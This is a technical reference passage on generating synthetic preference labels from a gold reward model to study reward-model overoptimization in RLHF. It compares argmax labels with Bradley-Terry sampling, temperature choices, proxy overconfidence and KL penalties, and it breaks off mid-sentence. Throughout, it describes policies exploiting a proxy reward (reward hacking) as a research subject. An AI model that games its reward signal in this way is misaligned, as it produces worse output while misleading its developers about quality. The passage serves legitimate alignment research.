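# Generating synthetic preference labels from gold reward scores

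## How a gold reward model stands in for human raters

A synthetic preference label is a record, made by a computer program rather than a person, that one response from a language model is better than another. Researchers use these labels to study a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots. In RLHF, people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict those picks, then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer changed so that it reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number instead of the next word. The number is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues,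 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models this way, using judgments from about 40 contractors.

A reward model copies human judgment imperfectly. Optimizing a chatbot against it lightly improves the responses, but with further optimization the responses get worse even as the score keeps rising. This is called overoptimization, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized chatbot does get better at earning the score, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality. It may produce long, confident answers that help nobody, or odd strings of rare words that happen to score well.

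Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observed this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained summarization models against one reward model to different degrees and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization produced summaries that the labellers liked better. With more optimization, their approval fell well below what the reward model predicted, and under the heaviest optimization, higher scores went with worse summaries.

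### The price of asking people

Tracing that curve properly requires judging a great many responses at many strengths of optimization. Human judgment is expensive even in ordinary amounts. Stiennon and colleagues' training set took labellers thousands of hours. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid crowdworkers $3,000 to compare 10,000 pairs of responses, and another $242 for each additional model they had humans evaluate. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimated that a human comparison costs about $1.30 in labour alone, while a pair that language models both write and judge costs one to two cents.

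Those prices are for fairly easy material. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators had to read a hard question and two long answers, and each choice took about seven minutes. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used 51 expert lawyers for 1,530 comparisons and a similar number of rubric scores, and values their time at $48,500. Companies buy in bulk, but Lambert says that even a smaller contract costs about $500,000, that delivery takes about six weeks, and that a good part of the early batches has to be thrown away. The labels also become less useful over time, because they work best when the responses come from a model closely related to the one being trained.

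A developer can pay for human labels once to build a product, but research on overoptimization has to keep paying for them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give three reasons in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*: estimating a preference probability takes many labels, the effects are small, and fitting a curve requires many points. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored all 12.5 million. The job took about 700 hours of GPU time. At the 30 cents that Dubois and colleagues paid per comparison, having crowdworkers do one comparison for each response would have cost about $3.75 million.

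Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a second reward model, called the gold reward model. This model is fixed, and the researchers define its score as the true reward. It supplies the labels used to train a separate proxy reward model, and the optimization then runs against the proxy. Labels become nearly free, and so does evaluating the results, because the researchers can use the gold model to get the "true" quality of any response instead of asking people to rate it.

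### The pipeline, step by step

A language model, called the policy, writes the responses. It has normally had some training on examples of good answers. The researcher gives it a prompt and samples two responses. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons this way and held out a tenth of them to test the proxy reward models.

Next, the gold reward model scores both responses. Take a prompt with three responses, A, B and C, whose gold scores are

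- A = 1.2
- B = 0.9
- C = -0.5

A single gold score means little, because adding the same constant to every score would not change how the responses compare. Gao and colleagues therefore shift the scale so that the initial policy's average response scores 0, and rescale it so that the gold scores have a variance of one. On that scale, response A is 1.2 standard deviations better than the policy's average response. The informative quantity is the score gap, the difference between the gold scores of the two responses in a pair. The gap is 0.3 between A and B, 1.4 between B and C, and 1.7 between A and C.

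Gao and colleagues used the reward model of Ouyang and colleagues, which has 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), as their gold model and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with at most 1.3 billion. The gold models are deliberately larger than the proxies. Human preferences are presumably too complicated for any reward model to capture in full, and the difficulty of copying a large gold model with a small proxy is meant to reproduce that problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) draws the same analogy, treating the human rater as a very large reward model that even a large proxy can only imitate.

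Researchers still routinely use this setup. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses an off-the-shelf 8-billion-parameter reward model for both the training labels and the final evaluation of the smaller policies. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) averages two gold models of about that size, which agree on 91.4% of pairs.

Then comes the step that this reference is about. The researcher turns the two gold scores into a label: this response preferred, that one not. For A and B, Gao and colleagues would mark A, as the higher scorer, every time. Others do it differently. Whatever the rule, a yes-or-no label is all that the proxy gets. It never receives the 1.2 or the 0.9. (Some gold models skip the scores altogether. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, use one that reads two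 stories and puts out a verdict, A or B.)

The proxy then trains on the labels, with the loss function that Stiennon and colleagues used for human comparisons:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response marked as preferred, $y_l$ the other response, and $r_\theta$ the proxy's score, which depends on its parameters $\theta$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all training pairs. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. The loss is therefore small when the proxy's scores give the labels high probability.

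Suppose the label marks A over B, but the untrained proxy scores A at 0.1 and B at 0.5. The gap is -0.4, which gives the labelled outcome a probability of 0.40 and a loss of 0.91. If training adjusts the parameters so that A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4, the probability rises to 0.55 and the loss falls to 0.60. After training on tens of thousands of pairs, the proxy's ranking resembles the gold model's, though not perfectly. Coste and colleagues' proxies matched the label on 60 to 75% of the pairs they had not trained on.

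With the proxy finished, the researcher optimizes against it, usually in one of two ways. Best-of-n leaves the policy alone: draw n responses to a prompt and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, in many small updates, each of which makes responses with high proxy scores more likely. It often includes a penalty for straying from the starting point, so that the quantity to be maximized is

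$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{init}}$ are the probabilities that the current and the initial policy give to the response, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, researchers usually measure the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy and the initial one. It is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability and grows as they diverge. For best-of-n, researchers commonly use the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 6 at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000, so the policy stays close to the initial one even when n is large. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain in score, so KL is reasonable for comparing amounts of optimization within one method but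 poor for comparing them between the two.

The last step is to run the gold model over the optimized responses and read off the average gold score.

### How the gold score rises and falls

As KL increases, the proxy score keeps rising. The gold score also rises at first, but more slowly, then peaks and declines. Any optimization past the peak is overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found that for best-of-n, the gold score is close to a parabola in the square root of the KL. They chose that form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the scores up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies reached higher gold peaks. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance.

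The clean curve is an average over many prompts, and results for single prompts are messier. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy's pick is a sponge, the right answer, with a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it is a rambling description of a tornado. The proxy score has risen from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score has fallen to -0.34, which is overoptimization. But at n = 30,000 the pick is a pothole, and its gold score is 0.55, so the gold model rates a wrong answer above the right one. This error doesn't matter for the experiment, which defines the gold score as the truth, but it does matter for drawing conclusions about people.

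Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their setup captures the mismatch between proxy and labels, but not the mismatch between labels and what people actually want. Raychev and colleagues are equally cautious about their own gold judge, which was trained on Reddit votes and agrees with held-out votes 79% of the time on human-written stories. Nobody knows how good the judge is on the strange texts that heavy optimization produces.

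The gold score does not always fall. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but Wang and colleagues kept one, and their gold score mostly levelled off while the proxy score kept rising. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the proxy's gain had no matching gain in gold score. When they loosened the penalty in one exploratory run, the gold score fell slightly. A plateau like this is wasted effort more than damage, and it does not meet the definition of overoptimization given above.

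### Why the labels might be too easy

Once the preference labels exist, the rest of the pipeline is the same as it would be with human raters. How closely the simulation resembles human data therefore depends on how the researcher turns gold scores into labels. If A scores only 0.3 higher than B, the researcher could label A the winner every time or only most of the time, make some labels wrong on purpose, or call the pair a tie. Each choice gives the proxy a different learning problem, and the common choices are suspected of making that problem easier than learning from people. If they do, the proxy ends up closer to its gold model than a real reward model gets to human judgment. Optimization then has fewer errors to exploit, so the gold score peaks later and drops less, and a developer who trusts the published curves would over-optimize a real chatbot.

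Dubois and colleagues saw quality rise and then fall when they optimized against reward models trained on human labels. The fall disappeared when the labels came from a single, very consistent GPT-4 prompt. GPT-4 was acting as a judge there, not as a gold reward model with scores, so the result doesn't establish whether gold labels would also remove the fall.

Three features of gold labels could be responsible. The first is controlled noise. The researcher decides how many labels are wrong, if any, and on which pairs, while human raters disagree with one another even when the researcher doesn't want them to. The second is transitivity. Labels that follow the scores must rank A above C if they rank A above B and B above C, but people sometimes choose C over A. The third is realizability. Because both models are networks of the same kind that give each response one number, some setting of the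 proxy's parameters might reproduce the gold scores exactly, and there is no such assurance for a human rater's judgments. Using a gold model much larger than the proxy partly guards against the third problem but doesn't address the other two.

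## Labelling the higher-scoring response as preferred

The simplest way to turn two gold scores into a label is to mark the response with the higher score as preferred, every time. This is the argmax rule, and Gao and colleagues used it for all of their comparisons. If $r^*$ is the gold score, the rule is

$$\text{preferred response} = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } r^*(x,A) > r^*(x,B) \\ B & \text{if } r^*(x,A) < r^*(x,B) \end{cases}$$

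with some further rule for exact ties.

This method uses only the order of the gold scores. If response A scores 0.3 higher than B and 1.7 higher than C, A is labelled as preferred in both pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those gaps correspond to a 57% and an 85% chance of preferring A, but the labels used to train the proxy don't show which pair was closer. Doubling or cubing all the gold scores would leave the training set unchanged.

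When the higher-scoring response is always labelled as preferred, no label is wrong by the gold model's standard, which makes the labels easier to learn from. No group of human raters can match this accuracy. But the labels don't show how much better one response is than the other, so the proxy has to estimate the difference and may do so badly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) argues that training on comparisons does nothing to keep the proxy's scores numerically close to the gold scores, and that this kind of mismatch can make the gold score fall exponentially under optimization.

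Gao and colleagues also tried drawing each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. They report in a footnote that they "observed noisier results", but give no temperature or numbers. Perhaps the validation losses jumped around, repeated runs gave different curves, or the points sat further from the fitted formula. They also don't say whether the gold score peaked earlier or fell further with sampled labels, which one would need to know to judge whether argmax labels understate overoptimization. Noise is a good reason to drop a method when the aim is to fit formulas to curves, as theirs was, but it isn't evidence about overoptimization in either direction.

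In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, and studied how the peak gold score grows with the number of comparisons. They used argmax labels by default and sampled labels as a check. Sampling changed 33.6% of the labels. With best-of-n, it lowered the R² of their formula for the peak gold score (the share of the variation that the formula accounts for) from 0.992 to 0.951 for the smallest proxies, and from 0.989 to 0.963 for proxies with 1.7 billion parameters. They suspect that it takes more comparisons for the errors in noisy labels to average out. These figures don't cover the decline in gold score after the peak.

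### Why the proxy's scores spread apart

Argmax labels have a side effect that follows directly from the loss function. Write $g$ for the proxy's score for the preferred response minus its score for the other one. The loss on that pair is then

$$-\log \sigma(g) = \log\left(1 + e^{-g}\right)$$

which shrinks as $g$ grows but never reaches zero. Suppose a proxy has learned to score A at 0.6, B at 0.4 and C at -0.2. The order is right on all three pairs. Now multiply every score by a constant:

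| Scores multiplied by | Gap A–B | Gap B–C | Gap A–C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.469 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 20 | 60 | 80 | below 0.000000001 |

The ranking is no better in the last row than in the first, but the loss has fallen almost to zero. Whenever $g$ is positive on every training pair, multiplying the scores by any constant above 1 makes every $e^{-g}$ smaller and so lowers the loss. Therefore, no finite set of scores minimizes the loss.

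But if the proxy orders even one training pair wrongly, that pair's $g$ is negative, so its loss grows roughly in proportion to the stretch and eventually outweighs the gains on all the other pairs. For example, if a proxy orders three quarters of its training pairs correctly, with a gap of the same size on every pair, its loss is lowest when that gap is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Argmax labels for one prompt are always consistent with one another because they come from a single list of scores, so any limit on the stretching has to come from the proxy or from how the researcher trains it.

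The proxy therefore becomes overconfident. With the scores multiplied by 10, it gives A an 88% chance of beating B, while the gold scores imply 57%. The proxy overestimates the probability implied by the gold scores, but not the probability that A is labelled as preferred. The argmax rule marks A over B every time, so a forecast of 100% would be exactly right for the labels.

Sampled labels don't fully prevent the problem. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The first option is compared with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once, and each result is sampled from the Bradley–Terry model. Whichever option wins the single comparison, the loss is lowest when the estimated reward gap between the first and third options is infinite. The third option has a 27% chance of winning, and optimizing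 the estimated reward would then select it even though its true reward is 0.

Reward modelling datasets normally have one comparison per pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that they often contain only half as many comparisons as responses, so each response appears once. A network that can memorize every pair separately will therefore widen the score gap within each pair, whether the labels are sampled or chosen by argmax. The two rules have different effects when the network has to treat similar pairs alike. Sampled labels will often disagree across similar pairs, which limits the gap, whereas argmax labels will mostly agree, except where the gold scores are close.

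### What certain preferences do to the KL penalty

Stretched scores can cause trouble later, when the researcher trains a policy against the proxy. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the argument. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ has a known best policy, in which the probability of a response is proportional to $\pi_{\text{init}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ this gives

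$$\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi(y)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{init}}(y')}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\; e^{-\left(r(y)-r(y')\right)/\beta}$$

Suppose that raters always prefer $y$ to $y'$. The Bradley–Terry model can only produce a probability of 1 if the reward gap is infinite, which makes the right-hand side zero for every value of $\beta$. The policy then gives $y'$ zero probability, however strong the penalty. In general, the penalty has less effect as the preferences get closer to certain.

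With finite gaps, the same effect appears gradually as the gap grows. Suppose the initial policy produces the two responses equally often and $\beta$ is 1. With a gap of 0.3, the best policy produces them 57% and 43% of the time. With a gap of 10, it produces the worse response about once in 22,000 samples. Raising $\beta$ to 10 at that gap brings the split back to 73% and 27%, but increasing the gap to 100 makes the worse response as rare as before.

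Preferences can also look certain when they aren't. If raters prefer $y$ 80% of the time, three comparisons will all favour $y$ about half the time, giving an observed preference rate of 100%. Argmax labels make every preference look certain, including the 57% preference for A over B.

This problem probably matters less for proxy reward models than the formula suggests. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues say that reward models in practice never reach the infinite scores that the loss calls for, and that this underfitting keeps the policy close to its starting point. Their experiments were small, with three possible responses, each pair compared once, and 18,000 training steps. They tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model, and it learned to choose the winning response every time at every penalty strength they tried. The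 result is clear for DPO but only suggests a possible problem for reward models. It has little bearing on Gao and colleagues' curves, because nearly all of their reinforcement learning ran without a KL penalty that the labels could weaken. The problem is a greater concern for studies that combine argmax labels with a penalty.

### What stops the growth in practice

Limited training time partly explains why the gap doesn't reach extreme values. The slope of the loss at a gap of $g$ has magnitude $\sigma(-g)$, which is 0.45 at a gap of 0.2, 0.12 at a gap of 2, and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. With plain gradient descent on a single pair, once the gap is large, each further unit takes nearly three times as many steps as the one before. Researchers usually stop training long before the gap becomes extreme. Aouad and colleagues, for example, went through their data only once.

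Training for a single pass should also keep the proxy's confidence roughly in line with its accuracy on new pairs. Every pair is new to the proxy when it arrives, so an overconfident proxy incurs a high loss on the next pair it gets wrong. Repeated passes remove this check, and Zhu and colleagues cite the InstructGPT work as evidence that a reward model's loss on unseen comparisons can increase after the first pass.

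Gao and colleagues tried training the proxy for extra passes on small datasets. A proxy that always predicts 50% has a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave an average loss of 0.686. Four passes barely lowered it, to 0.684, and did not change the gold score after optimization. One pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a substantially better gold score.

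Limited capacity also reduces overconfidence, because a small proxy can't order every pair in a large dataset correctly, and the misordered pairs limit the stretching, as in the calculation above. This is one reason to expect Gao and colleagues' 3-million-parameter proxies to be less overconfident than their 3-billion-parameter proxies, if both train for long enough.

Some researchers use regularization to discourage extreme scores. A reward model computes a score by multiplying its last layer's weights by an internal vector that represents the prompt and response, so it can stretch its scores by making those vectors longer. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) identified the spread in the vectors' lengths as the main reason reward models do badly on unfamiliar text. They added a penalty that pushes the scores in each training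 batch to sum to zero. To test it, they trained policies against proxies with and without the penalty and scored the policies with a gold model. In the second half of training, the gold score stagnated with the ordinary proxy but kept rising with the penalized one.

Hong and colleagues also tested the penalty on larger reward models, which they trained on an existing preference dataset and evaluated on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. The strongest penalty raised accuracy on pairs with subtle differences from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy barely changed. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) also describes probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models, and adds a KL term to the reward model's training loss to keep the reward gaps finite.

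### Recalibrating the proxy afterwards

Gao and colleagues knew that their labels left out the gold model's confidence. They corrected for this once the experiments were over, by rescaling each proxy's scores:

1. For each pair in a validation set, compute a soft label $p$, the preference probability that the gold scores imply. For the pairs A–B, B–C and A–C, the Bradley–Terry model gives 0.57, 0.80 and 0.85.
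2. Multiply all of the proxy's scores by a constant $c$ and measure the loss against the soft labels. With $g$ as the proxy's gap on a pair, the loss is $-\left[p \log \sigma(cg) + (1-p)\log \sigma(-cg)\right]$.
3. Keep the value of $c$ that makes the average loss smallest.

Unlike the training loss, this loss has a best scale. If the soft label is 0.57, for example, the loss penalizes both a forecast of 0.99 and a forecast of 0.10.

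The stretched proxy in the table has gaps of 2, 6 and 8, which give probabilities of 0.88, 0.998 and 0.9997, all far too high. Multiplying the gaps by the best constant, about 0.22, shrinks them to 0.43, 1.30 and 1.73 and lowers the probabilities to 0.61, 0.79 and 0.85. These are close to the soft labels but not equal to them. The gap between A and B is still too wide and the gap between B and C is a little too narrow, because a single constant changes the overall level of confidence but not the relative sizes of the gaps. A positive constant also cannot correct a pair that the proxy ranks in the wrong order.

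Recalibration does not affect best-of-n, because multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change which response scores highest. More generally, Sun and colleagues point out that selecting the best response requires only that the scores rank responses correctly, so any transformation that preserves the order will do. The gold curve is therefore the same before and after recalibration, and only the height of the proxy curve changes. Gao and colleagues read the gap between the two curves as a sign of how far the policy is exploiting the proxy, and that gap would mean little if every proxy had its own arbitrary scale.

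Reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, so their scale could affect training. Gao and colleagues thought it probably didn't, because they used the Adam optimizer, which divides each update by a running estimate of the size of recent gradients. If all the rewards are five times larger, the gradients are too, and the division cancels the factor. The researchers noted that details of the algorithm might still cause slight differences.

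With a KL penalty, the argument no longer works. Maximizing $c\,r - \beta\,\text{KL}$ gives the same policy as maximizing $r - (\beta/c)\,\text{KL}$, so if the proxy's scores are five times too large, a penalty coefficient of 0.1 acts like one of 0.02. The harm might still be limited. In the few runs where Gao and colleagues used a penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty worked much like stopping early. If so, a badly scaled proxy would change how far the policy moves by the end of training, but not the gold score it reaches at a given distance. They caution that this finding could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

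### Why researchers use the rule, and how widely

The argmax rule is deterministic, so two laboratories with the same gold model and the same responses will produce identical labels and have no random seed to report. The labelling also adds no random variance to the results, so researchers need fewer repeated runs to see a small effect.

Validation accuracy is also easier to interpret with argmax labels. A proxy that ranked every pair as the gold model does would match 100% of them. On Aouad and colleagues' sampled labels, about a third of which differ from the argmax labels, the same proxy would match only 66.4%, so an accuracy of 65% would be nearly perfect there but mediocre on argmax labels.

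Labelling the higher-scoring response as preferred also makes proofs simpler. Aouad and colleagues show that exact labels on every pair in a set of responses determine the full ranking of the set. With noisy labels, they must estimate the ranking from each response's share of wins, and the improvement they can guarantee depends on the amount of noise.

Nobody seems to have counted how many studies use the rule, but it is still in use. Aouad and colleagues, writing in September 2026, adopt it as their standard setting and cite Gao and colleagues for it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adds 15% label noise only in an appendix, which implies that the main experiments had none. The noise lowered the gold score for every training method in the comparison. The same appendix lists Gao and colleagues among the studies that trained proxies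 on noisy labels, although Gao and colleagues describe their labels as deterministic, so citations are evidently not a reliable guide to which rule a study used.

Raychev and colleagues use a similar rule, but their gold judge outputs verdicts instead of scores. During training, the proxy receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the judge's and 0 otherwise, so a narrow win counts the same as an overwhelming one.

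## Sampling labels from the Bradley–Terry model

Instead of always preferring the higher-scoring response, the researcher can bring chance into the comparison, so that the worse response sometimes wins, and wins more often when the two gold scores are close. For responses A and B to a prompt $x$, the researcher follows four steps:

1. Subtract one gold score from the other to get the score gap, $\Delta = r^*(x,A) - r^*(x,B)$.
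2. Divide the gap by the temperature, $T$.
3. Apply the logistic function. The result, $p = \sigma(\Delta/T)$, is the probability of labelling A as preferred.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. Label A as preferred if the number is below $p$, and B otherwise.

Aouad and colleagues sampled each label once and kept it fixed throughout training. If the proxy makes several passes over the data, resampling the labels on each pass would give it information about roughly how often each response wins, which a single human label doesn't provide.

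With gold scores of 1.2, 0.9 and -0.5 for A, B and C, the probabilities at several temperatures are:

| Temperature | A over B | A over C | B over C | Typical flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (argmax) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 97% | 94% | 17% |
| 1 | 57% | 85% | 80% | 27% |
| 2 | 54% | 70% | 67% | 37% |
| 10 | 51% | 54% | 53% | 47% |
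| very high (coin flip) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At T = 1, a random number of 0.63 for the first pair would make B the winner, and the dataset would not mark that label as an error. Most flips occur in close pairs. A loses to B 43% of the time but to C only 15%.

An equivalent method is to add noise to each gold score and then apply the argmax rule. The noise must come from a Gumbel distribution with scale T, which looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail. Sun and colleagues interpret this noise as the personal biases of raters drawn at random from a population. At T = 1, its standard deviation is 1.28, so if the gold scores have a variance of one, the noise varies more than the scores do.

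### Opposite conventions for temperature

Papers define the noise parameter in opposite directions, often with the same letter. Sun and colleagues multiply the gap by $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ means cleaner labels, while Aouad and colleagues divide by $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ means noisier ones. A setting of $\beta = 0.5$ is therefore T = 2 in the first paper, which would flip 37% of labels on typical scores, and T = 0.5 in the second, which would flip 17% on the same scores. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, also divide, but call the parameter $\omega$. $\beta$ is also the usual symbol for the strength of the KL penalty. The safest way to identify a paper's convention is to check whether the labels approach argmax or coin flips as the parameter grows.

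### Working out the flip rate

The last column of the table assumes that the gold scores of responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation $s = 1$. Variances add when one independent quantity is subtracted from another, so the gap between two responses is normal with mean 0 and variance $2s^2$. A label disagrees with the gold order with probability $\sigma(-|\Delta|/T)$. Averaging over all possible gaps gives

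$$\text{flip rate} = 2\int_0^\infty \frac{\varphi(z)}{1+e^{\sqrt{2}\,s z/T}}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The integral has no simple closed form, but a computer can evaluate it easily. With $s = 1$ and T = 1, the gap has variance 2 and the flip rate is about 27%.

Sun and colleagues work through the same example, but they seem to list their figures under the wrong score variances. For a score variance of 1 at T = 1, they report that 67.5% of labels are correct (32.5% flip), which is right only if the gap has a variance of 1. Their own derivation gives the gap a variance of 2, so the figure should be 72.5%, which they print under a score variance of 2. The slip doesn't affect their experiments, where the error rate is 5% at T = 0.1 and 38% at T = 2, close to the 4% and 37% in the table.

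### Why the temperature alone says little

The formula contains $s$ and $T$ only as the ratio $s/T$. Doubling every gold score has the same effect on the labels as halving the temperature, so readers can't tell how noisy a paper's labels are if it reports $T$ without the spread of its gold scores. Aouad and colleagues' guarantee for noisy labels also depends on this ratio. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, mostly leave the temperature out because rescaling the reward has the same effect.

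Rescaling the scores can therefore change the label noise unintentionally. Suppose a gold model's raw scores have a standard deviation of 3 within each prompt. Sampling from the raw scores at T = 1 flips about 12% of labels. If the researcher first rescales the scores to a standard deviation of 1, as is common, and leaves T at 1, the flip rate rises to 27%.

The share of flipped labels depends on how much gold scores vary within a prompt, because the two responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt. Gao and colleagues' normalization gives the gold scores an overall variance of 1, some of which may come from differences between prompts. If half of it does, the gap between the two responses' scores has a variance of 1 instead of 2, and sampling at T = 1 flips 32.5% of labels.

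The choice of pairs has an even larger effect. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues scored ten responses per prompt with the gold model, then built one kind of training set from the two middle-ranked responses and another from the best and the worst. If scores were normally distributed with unit variance and T = 1, the flip rate would be about 44% for the middle-ranked pairs and about 6% for the best-and-worst pairs.

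When gold scores have a limited range, Bradley–Terry sampling at a fixed temperature has a minimum error rate. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) takes its gold scores from a classifier that estimates the probability that a film review is positive, rescaled to run from -1 to 1. Its simulated rater adds random noise to these scores. With Bradley–Terry sampling at T = 1, even two reviews with the largest possible gap, 2, would get the wrong label 12% of the time.

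### Ways of choosing the temperature

The easiest choice is to leave the raw scores alone and set T to 1. Aouad and colleagues do this with their 70-billion-parameter gold model, and *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) puts the raw gaps of a 7-billion-parameter summarization model into the logistic function. A decent argument for this choice is that a reward model trained on human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss learns scores whose gaps predict how often people will prefer one response to the other. T = 1 reproduces the noise in human labels if those predictions are accurate; otherwise, the flip rate depends on how the gold model happened to be trained. The 33.6% flip rate that Aouad and colleagues report is what the formula gives for a within-prompt standard deviation of about 0.65.

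A second method fixes the amount of noise and then finds the scale that produces it. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) simulates preferences about pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and motorway traffic. The true reward functions for these tasks have very different scales. One subtracts ten trillion points if the patient dies, while another is the average speed of the vehicles. At a shared temperature, the labels could be nearly deterministic in one task and close to random in another. The paper therefore rescales the reward until the mean preference probability is 0.9, which gives a flip rate of about 10%. For normal scores with unit variance, this corresponds to T = 0.27.

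This method makes the noise comparable across tasks, but 0.9 is a round number rather than one measured from people. The calibration also holds only for the pairs used to set it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues calibrate on simulated runs of each task and then label pairs of imagined outcomes that differ in at most two features, so the flip rate on the training labels could be well above or below 10%.

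The third method, matching human disagreement, seems the most defensible if the gold model is standing in for people. A researcher could match either of two rates, which are easy to confuse. The flip rate is how often a rater contradicts the gold order. The rate of disagreement between two raters is higher, because either of them might flip. If each independently prefers A with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. With unit-variance normal scores and T = 1, a simulated rater agrees with the gold order 73% of the time and with another simulated rater 64% of the time.

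Suppose real raters agree with each other on 70% of pairs. A temperature T of about 0.7 reproduces this, with a flip rate of 22%. A researcher who mistook the 30% disagreement for a flip rate would set T to about 1.2, and the simulated raters would then agree on only 61% of pairs. An estimate of how many labels are wrong, however, can be used directly as the flip rate. Im and Li cite work suggesting that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular dataset of human comparisons, are noise. A flip rate of 25% would need T = 0.85.

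### Does the gold model know where people disagree?

Even when the overall rate matches, the noise may fall on the wrong pairs. Sampling mostly flips labels on pairs with similar gold scores, which is realistic only if people also disagree most on those pairs.

Reward models are often miscalibrated even on average. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses published reward models to estimate preference probabilities, then corrects those estimates for possible overconfidence with histogram binning. This method groups pairs by predicted probability and replaces each prediction with the observed share of preferences in its group. On two datasets, it brought the predictions closer to the observed frequencies. Binning can correct different levels of confidence by different amounts, whereas a temperature scales every reward gap by the same factor.

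But a well-calibrated model may still fail to identify which pairs people disagree on. Suppose it predicts a probability of 75% for a group of pairs. If people unanimously prefer the favored response in half of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, the observed share is still 75%. The prediction combines the model's uncertainty about people's preferences with actual disagreement among people, and most training data has only one label per pair, which isn't enough to separate the two. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) similarly criticizes standard Bradley–Terry training for treating differences between raters as noisy readings of a single true preference. People may disagree because they weigh safety against helpfulness differently, for example, so the paper trains automatic raters to predict the whole distribution of human judgments.

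*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gives some reason to doubt sampled labels for contested pairs. It compares model scores with human preference ratings on 500 examples, then on smaller and smaller subsets with the most disagreement between annotators. For one 70-billion-parameter reward model, the rank correlation falls from 0.25 on the full set to 0.11 on one of the narrower subsets. Some of this drop is expected, since contested pairs offer less of a clear preference to correlate with. The test also concerns the scores rather than the model's confidence. Still, a gold gap on such a pair seems to be weak evidence of what people prefer, and changing T would not fix this because the label's probability would still depend on that gap.

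### What the labels contain about the scores

Although sampling makes individual labels less accurate, in large enough numbers they contain something that argmax labels lack. If A beats B in 57.4% of a huge number of draws at T = 1, the logistic function can be run backwards:

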